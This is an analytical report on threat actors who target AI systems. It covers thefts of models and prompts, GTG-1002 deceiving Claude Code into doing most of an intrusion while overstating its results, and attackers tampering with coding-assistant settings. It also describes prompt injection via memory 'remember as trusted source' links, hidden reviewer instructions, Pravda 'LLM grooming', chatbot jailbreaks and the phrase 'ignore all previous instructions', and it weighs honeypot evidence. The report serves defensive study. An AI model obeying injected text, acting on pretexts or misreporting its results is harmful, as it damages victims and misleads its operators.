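In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several cases in which attackers stole files that included AI assets. The victims were technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes two of the cases. A healthcare organisation lost company data, drug research, AI research data and a model it had trained itself. A company that uses AI to generate media lost source code, prompts, model scripts, secrets such as passwords and API keys, and skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that tell an AI agent how to do a job.

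A thief can do different things with each of these.

| Asset | What a thief can do with it | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Run it, sell it, or test jailbreaks on it without being seen | Very little, as nobody can recall the copies |
| AI research data | Avoid expensive experiments, or train a rival model | Little, beyond suing anyone who uses it |
| Source code and model scripts | Rebuild parts of the product, or look for flaws to exploit later | Fix the flaws |
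| Prompts and skills | Imitate the product using another model, or learn which rules to get around | Rewrite them, though a rival can keep using the old ones |
| Secrets | Use or sell the accounts they open | Revoke them, preferably within hours |

The secrets are the easiest to turn into money. Help Net Security reports that Google found a server where an automated system sorted and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. The server has no known connection to these two cases. An extortionist who takes both prompts and keys can sell the keys even if the victim refuses to pay for the prompts.

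A specialised model is harder to sell. Few people could use a hospital's model for one kind of drug research, and a rival company that bought it would risk a lawsuit and perhaps prosecution. The thief can instead extort the victim, the only buyer certain to value the files. The ransom depends on how much harm publication would do. Publication could expose the healthcare organisation's secret drug research and complicate later patent applications. If the model was trained on patients' records, someone might also be able to extract personal details from it, although there are no reports that it contained any.

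It's less clear that the thieves went looking for AI. The healthcare organisation also lost ordinary company data, so the intruders may have copied everything they could reach and discovered the model later. The media company's business was AI, so almost any successful theft would have included some. ITmedia reports Google's finding that thefts aimed at AI assets increased during the quarter, but there are no public counts, and companies were also building more models that thieves could come across. UNC6508's search terms show what the group was looking for, but there is no comparable public evidence for the extortionists.

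Little else is reported about the extortionists. SiliconANGLE identifies those in the healthcare case only as "a group", and the victims are also unnamed. The coverage omits the size of the demands, how the attackers got in and whether anyone paid. Personal gain is the obvious motive and deserves high confidence. Their skill shouldn't be rated, because stealing a model from a badly protected server may be no harder than stealing an ordinary file.

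The attacks suggest that owners of private models have more reason to worry about break-ins than companies whose models are open to the public. Someone who wants a commercial model's abilities can try to copy them by sending it prompts, and ITmedia mentions one distillation campaign against Google's models that used more than 100 million. The public can't use a hospital's private model, so a thief has to break in to get it. The hospital is also unlikely to protect its model as well as Google protects Gemini. It would be sensible to store the model separately from prompts, code and keys, so that one stolen login doesn't give access to everything.

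### GTG-1002, and what deceiving a model involves

In November 2025, three months before Google's statement, Anthropic published the clearest report of a state-backed group attacking a frontier model's safeguards. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic had noticed the group in September 2025. It said the group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

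The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then examined networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to attacking it.

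UNC6508 was trying to steal AI research, whereas GTG-1002 wanted data on other organisations' computers, and Claude's safeguards were in its way. By the earlier test, GTG-1002 attacked both Claude and the thirty organisations. This doesn't contradict Google's statement, because Google was reporting its own observations and treats the same sort of deception by APT31 as misuse. A profile of GTG-1002 should therefore list the organisations as its main targets and Claude's safeguards as another.

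Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders check whether the same group has targeted them. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools the group used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. Others pointed out that a frightening story about Claude's abilities also advertised them.

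Anthropic's report already contained a partial answer to Tentler. It said that Claude often exaggerated its results, claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them. The attackers therefore seem to have had the same problems with the model as other users. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. This was a large correction, and it did not supply the indicators Beaumont wanted. Anthropic defended publishing the case by arguing that defenders needed to know about it and that the abilities that helped the attackers would also help defenders.

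Later events have made the technical part of Anthropic's account easier to believe. Help Net Security reports that by November 2026 Google had seen several groups use open-source AI frameworks in live intrusions. The frameworks found and exploited simple weaknesses and adjusted their tactics to the results. The FBI warned that attackers had used one of these frameworks, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. But these groups had newer models than GTG-1002, and their success can't confirm Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent or its attribution to China. It seems justified to have high confidence that someone misused Claude to attack other organisations, and medium confidence that the Chinese state was behind it, since Anthropic has not released its evidence for the attribution.

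Anthropic (2026) reports catching others besides GTG-1002 misusing Claude, including suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions.

### Newer cases

Google's report of 16 November 2026 contains the best challenge to its own February statement. The suspected North Korean group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE did more than deceive a model when it tampered with Claude Code. According to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, the group sent its targets to fake meeting websites that persuaded them to run a malicious script. It changed settings files in the company's internal code repositories, so a developer who had never spoken to the fake recruiter could infect her own machine by starting the assistant in one of those projects.

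The group also tried to disguise its access as part of an AI tool. According to Hindustan Times, it created GitHub access tokens and named them after Microsoft Copilot. An administrator reviewing a list of tokens would probably expect to find one for a coding assistant. Requiring a named owner for every token would make this trick harder, because nobody at the company would recognise the false one.

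By this report's definition, which counts the software through which people use a model as part of the system, a suspected state-backed group directly attacked a generative AI system in 2026. Anthropic's servers and the Claude model were untouched, and the altered files belonged to the customer, but Claude Code reads those files each time it starts. Google's statement was about 2025, so it can still be true, but it no longer describes the present.

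Given the targets, this group was presumably after money or access to cryptocurrency, so even it seems to have attacked the assistant to reach something else. Other spies may also pick up AI credentials while pursuing something else. Help Net Security's account of Google's September findings describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that controlled hacked machines and collected credentials with Shai-Hulud, also the name of the worm that spread through npm in 2025. Credentials on a developer's computer would often include keys for AI services. Google did not report that the group was looking for these keys or used any it found.

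## Who tries to change what a deployed model says?

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had to get into companies before it could tamper with their developers' coding assistants. Other people change a model's answers without breaking into anything, by putting text where the model will read it. They include bored internet users, marketing departments, academics and a Russian propaganda network, and many have committed no crime.

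### Why text is enough

Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as text, as in the example of the claimant's letter. Markers show where the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents begin, and developers train models to follow instructions from the operator and the user rather than from a web page. This training makes models more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. In ordinary software, a programmer can set a database to treat whatever a customer types in the "name" box as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent setting that makes them treat a web page only as something to read.

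An attacker therefore only has to write a sentence that resembles an instruction, which takes at most "minimal" skill on the STIX scale. Developers can block known phrases, but anyone can reword or translate a request. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

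Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that a filter stopping 99 percent of attacks is effectively worthless because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The argument is strongest for theft, where a single success can expose private files. A company that wants thousands of people's assistants to recommend it needs its attacks to work often, so the same filter would defeat its plan.

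### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within a day, users got it to post abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to PCWorld. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Lee did not explain the method. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Learning phrases would be a much more serious weakness than only repeating them, because a few users could change what Tay said to everyone else instead of each producing one offensive post at a time.

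The users had no obvious way to make money from this, so their most likely motives were amusement and notoriety. The posts insulted people and damaged Microsoft's reputation, and both harms are hard to measure. Most chatbots today don't learn permanently from each conversation, as people thought Tay did. But many now keep a memory for each user, and companies have made use of it.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

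An assistant's memory stores facts and preferences, such as a user's wish for formal answers, and applies them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes businesses that add their own entries to this memory. A business puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the business as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the business weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten about the button.

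Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in links sent by email. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. There are probably many more, because the researchers could not count buttons on web pages that nobody had emailed. The most aggressive requests put whole passages of advertising into the memory. Free tools supply the code, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means making a website appear higher in search results.

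Microsoft demonstrates the trick with a made-up website but gives no success rate. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred. Its examples of harm, such as a small firm that goes bankrupt after bad investment advice, are hypothetical. The study is good evidence that companies are trying the trick, but it doesn't show that anyone bought something because of it.

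Users can check what their assistant remembers and delete anything they didn't add. They can also hover over a button to see where it leads. Microsoft advises security staff to search email and chat for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Assistants could ask for permission before saving anything from a link, which would help people who never look at their settings.

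Microsoft calls the businesses "not threat actors" because they are real companies rather than hackers or scammers. But they still change a stranger's assistant by deceiving its user, who agreed to a summary and got an altered memory as well. By the test used earlier, this is an attack, though a mild one. There would be nothing to object to if the button openly offered to add the company to the user's trusted sources.

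### What hidden instructions on web pages ask for

An instruction hidden in a web page can take effect when an assistant reads the page, without anyone clicking on anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) concludes that such instructions are already on the web and are a growing source of tension between automated AI tools and the websites they read.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages in which Truffle Security had found working keys. According to SecurityWeek, the company looked for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. There were many false alarms because, as Google points out, research papers, blog posts and security articles often quote prompt injections to explain them.

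Some of the remaining instructions were harmless pranks, and others gave AI tools helpful guidance about the page. Some website owners wanted to improve their position in AI answers, like the businesses in Microsoft's study, while others wanted to keep AI agents away. An instruction to leave is like a no-entry sign, so it's hard to call it an attack on the agent's owner.

Only a small number of the instructions tried to steal data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of an instruction to email out a computer's network address, its list of user accounts and the folder that holds its login keys. Only an agent with access to files and email could have carried this out, so the most useful protection is to withhold those permissions from any agent that reads strangers' web pages.

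Google saw few advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers have not yet begun to use this research on a large scale. That may be true of public web pages, but a search for known patterns will miss new ones. The search also didn't cover social media, which Google left for a later study, or private email, which a public archive doesn't contain. A thief who wants one company's files would do better to email a malicious prompt to that company than to wait for its assistant to visit a website. The results suggest that most prompt injection on public pages is not theft, but they don't show how common theft is elsewhere.

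### Instructions for AI reviewers

Academics have used the same trick on each other. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review, by researchers at 14 institutions, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea. The instructions were in white or tiny type that people would overlook but a model would read. Some were to give only a positive review.

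One author at Waseda defended the hidden text as a way to catch lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI, which many conferences forbid. A co-author of another paper, at KAIST, called the practice inappropriate. The defence would be more convincing if the text had asked for something harmless but recognisable, such as an unusual phrase in the review. An author who asks for praise can expose a reviewer only by reporting a favourable review, and benefits if nobody notices the text.

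The 17 papers show that people tried the trick, but they don't show that it got any paper an undeserved acceptance. It doesn't work on a reviewer who reads the paper themselves, and a conference can detect it by comparing the text a computer extracts from the paper with the text visible on the page.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to change what chatbots say involves Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of about 150 websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, in dozens of languages. The company counted 207 false claims on them.

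Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. It traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by the developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. This profile therefore has unusually detailed information on who runs the network, but almost none on its resources. NewsGuard described the network in a headline as well funded and based in Moscow, but its report gives no budget and places the company that runs the sites in Crimea.

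Hardly anyone reads the sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million. But the network published about 3.6 million articles a year, according to the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The group recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so unpleasant for people to use that their main audience seemed to be machines. In February 2025 it named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in bulk so that models will repeat them.

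NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a round table there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quote shows that one pro-Russian propagandist had the idea, but NewsGuard doesn't say that Dougan runs Pravda. The network began in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so influencing chatbots can hardly have been its original purpose. Viginum found that the network used search engine optimisation, and a site built to manipulate search rankings will also reach chatbots that search the web. It seems justified to have high confidence that the sites were meant for machines, but only medium confidence that their operators are now targeting chatbots.

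The articles can reach a chatbot by two routes. Developers may collect them as training data, and the claims could then influence the model's parameters months later. The chatbot may also find an article through a web search while answering a question, which can happen on the day of publication. The second route is easier to document because the chatbot often lists its sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that links to the network had also appeared on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training.

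The Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, published by Centrum.cz, warns that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. The study it cites, by Anthropic and two British institutes, showed only that models could be trained this way to produce gibberish when given a particular trigger phrase. Getting a model to present a false claim about Ukraine as true is harder, since the training data usually contains many documents that contradict it.

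### Did chatbots repeat the claims?

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then in the role of someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 percent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22 percent and gave no useful answer in the rest. Only 56 answers, about 12 percent, linked to one of Pravda's false stories. Since Pravda copies its material, a chatbot that repeated a claim without such a link could have found it elsewhere.

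*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal on misinformation, reached a very different conclusion. The study tested four chatbots with 13 questions in English, each asked several times from Britain and Switzerland on 22 April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited Pravda. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and about 9 percent of the answers to those five cited Pravda, not far below NewsGuard's 12 percent. The studies differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the claims. NewsGuard included prompts designed to get around safeguards, counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution, and tested more chatbots. A third of its prompts tested what a propagandist could get from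 a chatbot, rather than what an ordinary reader would see.

The Harvard researchers attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have written little or nothing. They found that chatbots cited Pravda almost entirely in answers about obscure claims, and they argue that successful grooming would have affected all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow, because a propagandist has most to gain where nobody has published a rebuttal. The researchers also mention that people can create data voids deliberately. Pravda republishes so much that it would fill many voids even if its operators weren't targeting them, so the pattern doesn't show what they intended.

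Later audits also looked at other Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, examined how chatbots used Russian state media. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports the main figures. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test by the think tank Demos of claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the number of answers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes from StratCom, a NATO-accredited research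 centre in Riga, and covers Latvia's 2026 election.

| Audit | Systems tested | Time | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Copilot and Gemini | Published March 2025 | 450 answers | 34% repeated a false claim; 12% linked to Pravda's false stories |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 | 22 April 2025 | 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
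| ISD, reported by Desmarais | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek V3.2 | Published October 2025 | Over 300 questions in five languages | Almost one in five answers cited Russian state sources |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | Five models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 | Published July 2026 | 3,000 answers | 16.6% treated the claims in a way that could help the propagandists; 52% rejected them |
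| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Published October 2026 | 128 answers from each | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | 2026 Latvian election | 18,263 answers | 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show a trend. GDI's 70 percent, for example, includes answers that attributed the claim to its source and warned about it. When researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral presented the claims as true in about 34 percent of all its answers, compared with about 20 percent for Claude. Researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and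 its answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

The Demos test is also weak evidence about current products. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested had been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said Demos had tested a raw model instead of the company's finished assistant.

The Latvian study is the best evidence on Pravda itself, and it suggests that the network matters much less than its reputation would lead people to expect. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources, or 1 percent, led to Pravda. The assistants mostly cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. In a smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR, described by Centrum.cz, chatbots cited Pravda in two of 30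 queries.

Language made the biggest difference. The assistants cited hostile sources in 4 percent of their answers in Latvian and 34.6 percent of those in Russian. The rate did not rise before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think the citations resulted mainly from how the assistants search for sources rather than from a coordinated campaign. Hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't explain most of the citations either. An assistant that searches in Russian will find a lot of Russian state media regardless of what anyone in Crimea publishes.

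The centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had drawn the opposite conclusion in September. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026), he said someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately, partly because a test in another country had produced no similar results. But the November study found that 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers about Sweden's election also cited hostile sources. Sārts may have been relying on early results or a different country. The November study's explanation deserves more weight because the study is much larger than the test he described, which had just over 50 questions.

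Researchers can still only guess how many people see such answers. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the European Union get at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It takes the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, treats that as the number of monthly visits, and uses Google search trends to estimate how many of those visits concern Ukraine. Each step is rough, and the errors multiply. Chatbot companies could count these answers, but researchers have had to rely largely on artificial questions.

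GDI tested the effect of blocking 191 known propaganda sites on Claude's answers. Without the block, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one answer. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often with the block as without it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. GDI compiles such lists for advertisers, so it had a reason to hope for a better result. Blocking these sites doesn't keep out claims that have been copied on other sites.

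Naming sources more clearly in answers would probably help more. Defence24 reports that only 42 of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the text. A reader who sees "according to Sputnik, which the Russian state owns" can decide how much to believe. New reporting would also fill data voids, but newspapers can't be expected to investigate every Russian claim to have captured a village.

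### Pranksters, jailbreakers and researchers

Some people attack chatbots openly. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, and it agreed to sell him a Chevrolet for one dollar. A month later, a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the service. The dealer did not have to hand over a car, and the main damage in both cases was embarrassment. A shop can avoid losing money this way by having ordinary software set prices, which the chatbot cannot change.

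Other hobbyists specialise in jailbreaks. One of the best known, who uses the name Pliny the Prompter, publishes ways around the safeguards of new models, often within hours of their release. The motives seem to be mainly attention and the pleasure of solving a puzzle, along with a belief that such restrictions don't work. Published jailbreaks help developers find weaknesses, but anyone else can use them too. Jailbreaks were the most popular AI subject on the criminal forums that Bitsight studied, and Storm-2139's users shared wordings that got past Microsoft's image filters.

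A jailbreak can also be used against someone else's misuse of AI. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) presents jailbreaking as a way for people to resist AI-run bots on social media and calm hostile exchanges. The title is a phrase that users send to a suspicious account, hoping it will ignore its instructions and reveal that it is a bot. The bot's operator has not agreed to this, but if the operator is secretly using the bot to deceive people, exposing it is much easier to excuse than jailbreaking a shop's chatbot for fun.

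Whether hobbyists and researchers who defeat a model's safeguards are threat actors depends on the definition. If the term covers anyone who deliberately attacks a computer system, it includes those who do so without permission, even with good motives. OASIS defines threat actors by malicious intent, which would exclude most hobbyists and researchers. This narrower definition is fairer to them but difficult to apply, because a provider can't see the motive behind a prompt. UNC2814 and APT31 both posed as security professionals to get help from Gemini, so a provider can't rely on a user's claim to be testing the model.

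Permission is easier to check than intent. Several AI companies invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks and pay for successful ones, and a tester who follows the programme's rules is not attacking anyone. Outside these programmes, what a person did with the result is better evidence of intent than what they say about it. A researcher who stops after showing that a flaw exists and reports it to the developer is less likely to be an attacker than one who downloads customers' files. The Amazon Q intruder claimed to be exposing bad security but planted instructions to delete users' files, which is not a responsible way to test it.

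Disclosure also works less well for models than for ordinary software. A researcher who finds a software bug usually tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes the details, by which time the attack no longer works on updated machines. A developer can block a particular jailbreak, but a reworded version may still succeed, so waiting reduces the risk without removing it. Researchers can describe the general weakness and leave out the working prompt. How much they leave out should depend on what the jailbreak produces, since a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with a weapon is dangerous to publish, unlike one that only makes it swear.

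## How far can the published profiles be trusted?

Neither a provider reading prompts nor a security firm watching a decoy server can see the sender's motive. In January 2026 GreyNoise reported 91,403 "attack sessions" on decoy servers that appeared to run Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Many outlets repeated the figure, although GreyNoise thought some of the traffic probably came from researchers.

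### What GreyNoise recorded

GreyNoise described two campaigns between October 2025 and January 2026. In one, somebody tried to make its decoys connect to outside servers, which would reveal a particular weakness. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 percent had the same technical fingerprint, so they probably came from the same tool. The sender checked for success with a service that security testers commonly use. GreyNoise concluded that the requests probably came from researchers or bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. It added that the scale, and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, suggested they were pushing the limits of legitimate research.

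The other campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two IP addresses opened 80,469 sessions and tried to reach more than 70 models from all the main developers. The messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", and the next most common asked how many states there are in the United States. Any answer shows that a model is present, and the wording can help identify it. GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for badly configured proxies that would give access to paid models. It called this the work of a professional threat actor, mainly because the same two addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 known software flaws.

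These two addresses account for 88 percent of all sessions, so the total mostly measures how often two machines sent trivial messages. It is also unclear what GreyNoise counts as a session. Its figures for five prompts add up to 88,570, about 8,000 more than the number of sessions in the campaign. One session may have contained several prompts, or the list may include other visitors' prompts.

GreyNoise argues that 80,000 requests "represent investment". This argument is weak because the requests averaged about five a minute, which a simple script can send from two cheap rented servers. The addresses' history is better evidence, but a hosting company can rent the same address to several customers in turn, so the earlier activity may have come from someone else. Medium confidence that the sender was hostile seems about right.

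### What a decoy cannot show

The same traffic fits several motives. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported the same question in the logs of a separate honeypot. He thought the sender wanted to find open models to use, and not necessarily to break into anything. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew (2026) that a list of such models would be valuable to brokers who sell access. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, suggested that someone could also ask a company's model about confidential data. All these plans start with finding a server that answers, which is the only step the decoys recorded.

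GreyNoise's records, like Pillar Security's, cover only attempts on decoys, so they can't show whether the two addresses ever found a real server or harmed its owner. *GreyNoise Findings*, by the AI security company Zenity, reports that Zenity searched its customers' data for the addresses and prompts GreyNoise had published and found no matches. This is reassuring for Zenity's customers, but it is weak evidence about companies that leave a model open to the internet and unmonitored.

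Decoys reveal more if they let an intruder go further. One run by the internet company Akamai captured a program that gives an intruder lasting access and installs software for mining cryptocurrency. That is good evidence of a financial motive, unlike a message that only says "hi". But it doesn't measure damage, because the program never reached a real victim through the decoy.

Zenity Labs ran its own decoys from February to June 2026 and recorded about 60,000 simple messages and version checks from 235 addresses. It acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques, but treats the lack of "verified intent", together with the volume, as a sign of a malicious campaign, even though unknown intent is not evidence of bad intent. Zenity Labs also points out that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. This is more persuasive, but an address can be flagged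 just for scanning, so Zenity Labs may partly be counting the same evidence twice.

The volume of scanning is a particularly poor guide to intent. GreyNoise's March bulletin, *Attackers Found the AI Stack. Everything Else Got Worse* (2026), reports that scanning of industrial control systems rose to about six times its earlier level, with 828,696 sessions, and calls the surge mostly benign. It also describes people scanning for API keys in coding assistants' configuration files. These scans were presumably far fewer, but they are more worrying because someone who only wants to count exposed servers doesn't need their owners' keys.

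### Was this the first confirmed attacker?

In *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, credited the honeypot operators GreyNoise and Defused with the first public confirmation that a threat actor was targeting AI systems. He argued that well-meaning researchers would not use IP addresses with a record of exploiting flaws, and that the noisy scanning suggested a criminal who wanted money.

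Several earlier cases contradict him. Sysdig described thieves trying to reach Claude models in May 2024, and Microsoft sued Storm-2139 that December. By early 2025, Hackread and other outlets had published the names of four alleged members. The Nx attack and Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 also came before GreyNoise's study. The evidence against Storm-2139 is also stronger than GreyNoise's. Microsoft's evidence included named suspects, customers whose keys had been stolen and pictures of real people, while GreyNoise had two addresses and some decoys.

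Bargury may have meant something narrower, such as the first attacker seen searching for AI systems that companies had left exposed. But GreyNoise thinks this attacker wanted free access to commercial models, as did the thieves Sysdig described. The attacker found victims in a different way, but that hardly makes this the first attack on AI.

He also inferred that the attacker understood AI, because the attacker sometimes asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Older models often got this wrong, so the answer helps distinguish strong models from weak ones. But the question had circulated widely on social media and made up only about 2 percent of the listed prompts. Asking it shows that the sender had read about chatbots, which is "minimal" skill at most.

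### Who writes the profiles, and who can check them?

Zenity sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if companies believe attackers are already looking for their AI systems. In its post on GreyNoise's findings, Zenity repeats Bargury's claim and then explains how its products would help. Most attacker profiles come from organisations in a similar position. Microsoft was suing the people it described, and GreyNoise sells threat intelligence.

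This can happen without anyone lying. Security firms investigate far more cases than they publish, and they naturally choose the ones that will interest buyers. Victims often have a reason to stay silent, because they can lose customers by admitting a break-in. Bargury himself writes that companies can still keep breaches of their AI systems out of public view. Security firms may therefore exaggerate the threat while victims' silence understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

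Outsiders could correct for some of this if they could see the logs, but they rarely can. GreyNoise did better than most by publishing the addresses, prompts and technical fingerprints, so Zenity could search for them. Critics of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 had wanted the same kind of detail. But others can use published indicators only to confirm that the traffic existed. Stevens's logs support GreyNoise's account of the question about states, but they can't show that a professional sent it.

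Logs also contain only the attackers that somebody noticed. Suppose there are 40 groups, half of them careful and half careless. If investigators catch 5 percent of the careful groups and 80 percent of the careless ones, they will publish about 17 profiles, 16 of them about careless groups. A reader would conclude that nearly all attackers are careless, when only half are. Published profiles will overstate the share of careless groups whenever those groups are easier to catch.

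Published profiles probably understate how skilled the average attacker is, because careless attackers are more likely to be caught. The campaign GreyNoise noticed was very easy to catch because two addresses sent all the traffic. If the same traffic had been spread over 2,000 addresses, each would have sent fewer than four sessions a day. TeamPCP's spokesman was traceable through his old nicknames, while UNC6508 stayed inside a university for two years. The profiles also depend on where investigators look. A decoy that imitates Ollama attracts people who are looking for model servers, and we learn nothing from it about someone who bribes an employee.

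### How one report becomes many

News outlets reported GreyNoise's findings with varying care. SecurityWeek kept the two campaigns separate in *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*, and IT Brew wrote of "possible attackers". Underhill (2026), in *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*, mentioned that some of the activity might be research but still concluded that the efforts were "deliberate and well-resourced". ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, described all of the activity as a large-scale wave of attempted cyberattacks in *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026).

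TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* claims that the evidence "confirmed" a malicious actor. It also applies GreyNoise's remark about the probable researchers to the other campaign. The article credits BleepingComputer, another news site, so it was probably a summary of a summary. A Hackread headline, *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*, seems to say the fake servers belonged to the hackers.

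These articles all draw on the same set of data. Stevens and Defused add data from their own decoys. Likewise, several outlets summarised Google's September report. Their agreement makes it more likely that they summarised it correctly, but no more likely that Google's findings are true.

Corrections spread less well than the original claims. On 30 December 2025 the security firm Koi published a report that linked websites belonging to MeetingTV, a videoconferencing start-up, to a Chinese hacking operation. In February Koi removed one of MeetingTV's web addresses from the report and said it had no evidence of a connection. By then, other security companies had added MeetingTV to their lists of dangerous sites. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that some were still blocking it in June. MeetingTV's chief executive said there were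 hundreds of lists and that most of the companies he contacted ignored him or told him their customers would expect the block to stay.

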